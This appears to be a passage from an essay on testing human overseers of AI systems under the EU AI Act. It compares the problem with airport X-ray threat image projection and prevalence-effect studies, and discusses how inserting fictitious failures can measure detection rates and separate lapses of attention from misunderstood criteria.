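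For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, Article 14 requires at least two competent and trained people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in areas such as policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both will confirm only 4% of them when their mistakes are independent, but the full 20% when they make the same mistakes, for example because the same trainer taught them too loose a standard for a match.

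### Fictitious threats in airport X-ray screening

Overseers who rarely see a failure get little practice or feedback. Airport security officers have the same problem, since most will never find a real bomb in a bag.

Airports deal with this through threat image projection. While an officer examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally inserts a fictitious threat. It either adds a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag or shows a stored image of a whole bag that contains one. After the officer decides, a message reveals that the threat was fictitious, and the software records whether the officer caught it. These images work like hidden gold items with immediate feedback.

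The European Commission's 2015 aviation security rules (Implementing Regulation 2015/1998) also require officers who operate X-ray equipment to recertify at least every three years. They take a standardized test on interpreting images, and their employer or the authority evaluates their performance at work. The EU already requires periodic retesting for this one group of people who look for rare failures, but the AI Act contains no such rule for overseers.

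People's reluctance to report rare targets, described earlier, can cause many misses. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013) reported that newly trained officers also missed more threats when threats were rare. Neither group had forgotten what it was looking for, so these misses don't indicate a loss of understanding.

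Practice with frequent targets can help people search for rare ones. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave people short bursts of searching with common targets and full feedback. People then kept a better threshold for reporting a target during the next stretch, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. The bursts were a kind of refresher training that restored a threshold rather than teaching a definition.

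Laboratory evidence doesn't establish how well officers detect real threats at work, and their scores on inserted images may overstate their ability. Officers can become familiar with the library of stored images, and a smuggler can pack a bag in a way those images don't show. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests also involved body scans and hand searches, so the figure isn't an error rate for X-ray images, but it is a reason not to judge a checkpoint by its routine scores.

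### Inserted failures for AI overseers

The main attraction of inserted failures is that they provide enough cases to measure. Suppose an overseer reviews 200 AI decisions a day, five days a week, and one decision in 1,000 is a serious failure. The overseer then meets about one failure a week. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points either way, the deployer needs

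n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

failures, where 1.96 is the normal distribution value for 95% confidence. Collecting 62 real failures would take more than a year, and the deployer would only know about those that someone eventually discovered. If one decision in 50 is an inserted failure, the overseer sees four a day, and the deployer has its 62 cases in about 16 working days.

The inserted failures also change the performance the deployer is measuring. This overseer now encounters failures about 21 times as often as before, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The result describes how well the overseer works with the insertions in place, so a deployer who stops inserting failures after a good month may lose part of the benefit.

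The deployer must also count false alarms, because an overseer could catch every failure without understanding the criteria, simply by rejecting every AI decision. In the same way, an officer could catch every fictitious bomb by sending every bag for a search.

Even a carefully measured detection rate doesn't distinguish failures of attention from failures of understanding. Suppose a company tells its recruiters to overrule the AI system whenever it marks applicants down for taking parental leave. To test them, the company inserts a fictitious applicant with a one-year gap for parental leave and an unfairly low ranking. One recruiter doesn't notice the gap, and another notices it but believes the rule covers only gaps of a few months. Both let the ranking stand, so the software records two identical misses.

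To find out whether a recruiter overlooked the gap or doesn't know the rule, the deployer can point out the gap and the reason for it, and ask whether the ranking should stand. A recruiter who overlooked the gap will now say no, and probably needs more time per applicant or a form that displays gaps clearly. One who doesn't know the rule will still say yes, and needs to learn it. Under the aviation rules, officers take an image test and their employer also has a record of their performance at work, so the two can be compared in the same way as raters' results on an announced test and on hidden gold items.

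Studies of oversight that report only how many errors people caught can't show whether people missed the rest because they didn't know the criteria or because they weren't paying attention. An experiment could separate these causes by giving every participant the written criteria, having them supervise an AI system with a known number of faults, and then returning each missed fault with the relevant detail marked. The share of misses that participants then correct would show how often attention was the problem. Because the marking hints that something is wrong, the researchers should also mark details in some correct decisions. Otherwise, a participant who objects to everything marked would appear to know the criteria.

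The comparison with X-ray screening is limited because a gun is prohibited in any bag, while an AI system can fail in ways nobody has seen before. A library of known failures can only test whether overseers recognize the failures in it. Those failures may also become easier to spot once a new version of the system stops producing them, just as old gold items can when a chat model improves.

Inserting failures into live work can also cause harm. Airports avoid this by showing the message immediately after the officer's decision, before anyone searches the bag for a nonexistent bomb. A company that tests with a fictitious job applicant only has to remove the applicant before it sends out invitations. But a false alarm on a hospital ward could draw a nurse away from a real patient, so a deployer there would do better to run the exercise on recorded cases, outside the live system.

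Deployers of high-risk systems should have recorded cases available, because Article 26 requires them to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer also stores what the overseer saw and decided, and data protection law allows the reuse, it can check for drift as hidden repeats do with raters, by showing overseers some of their own old cases again without the outcome.
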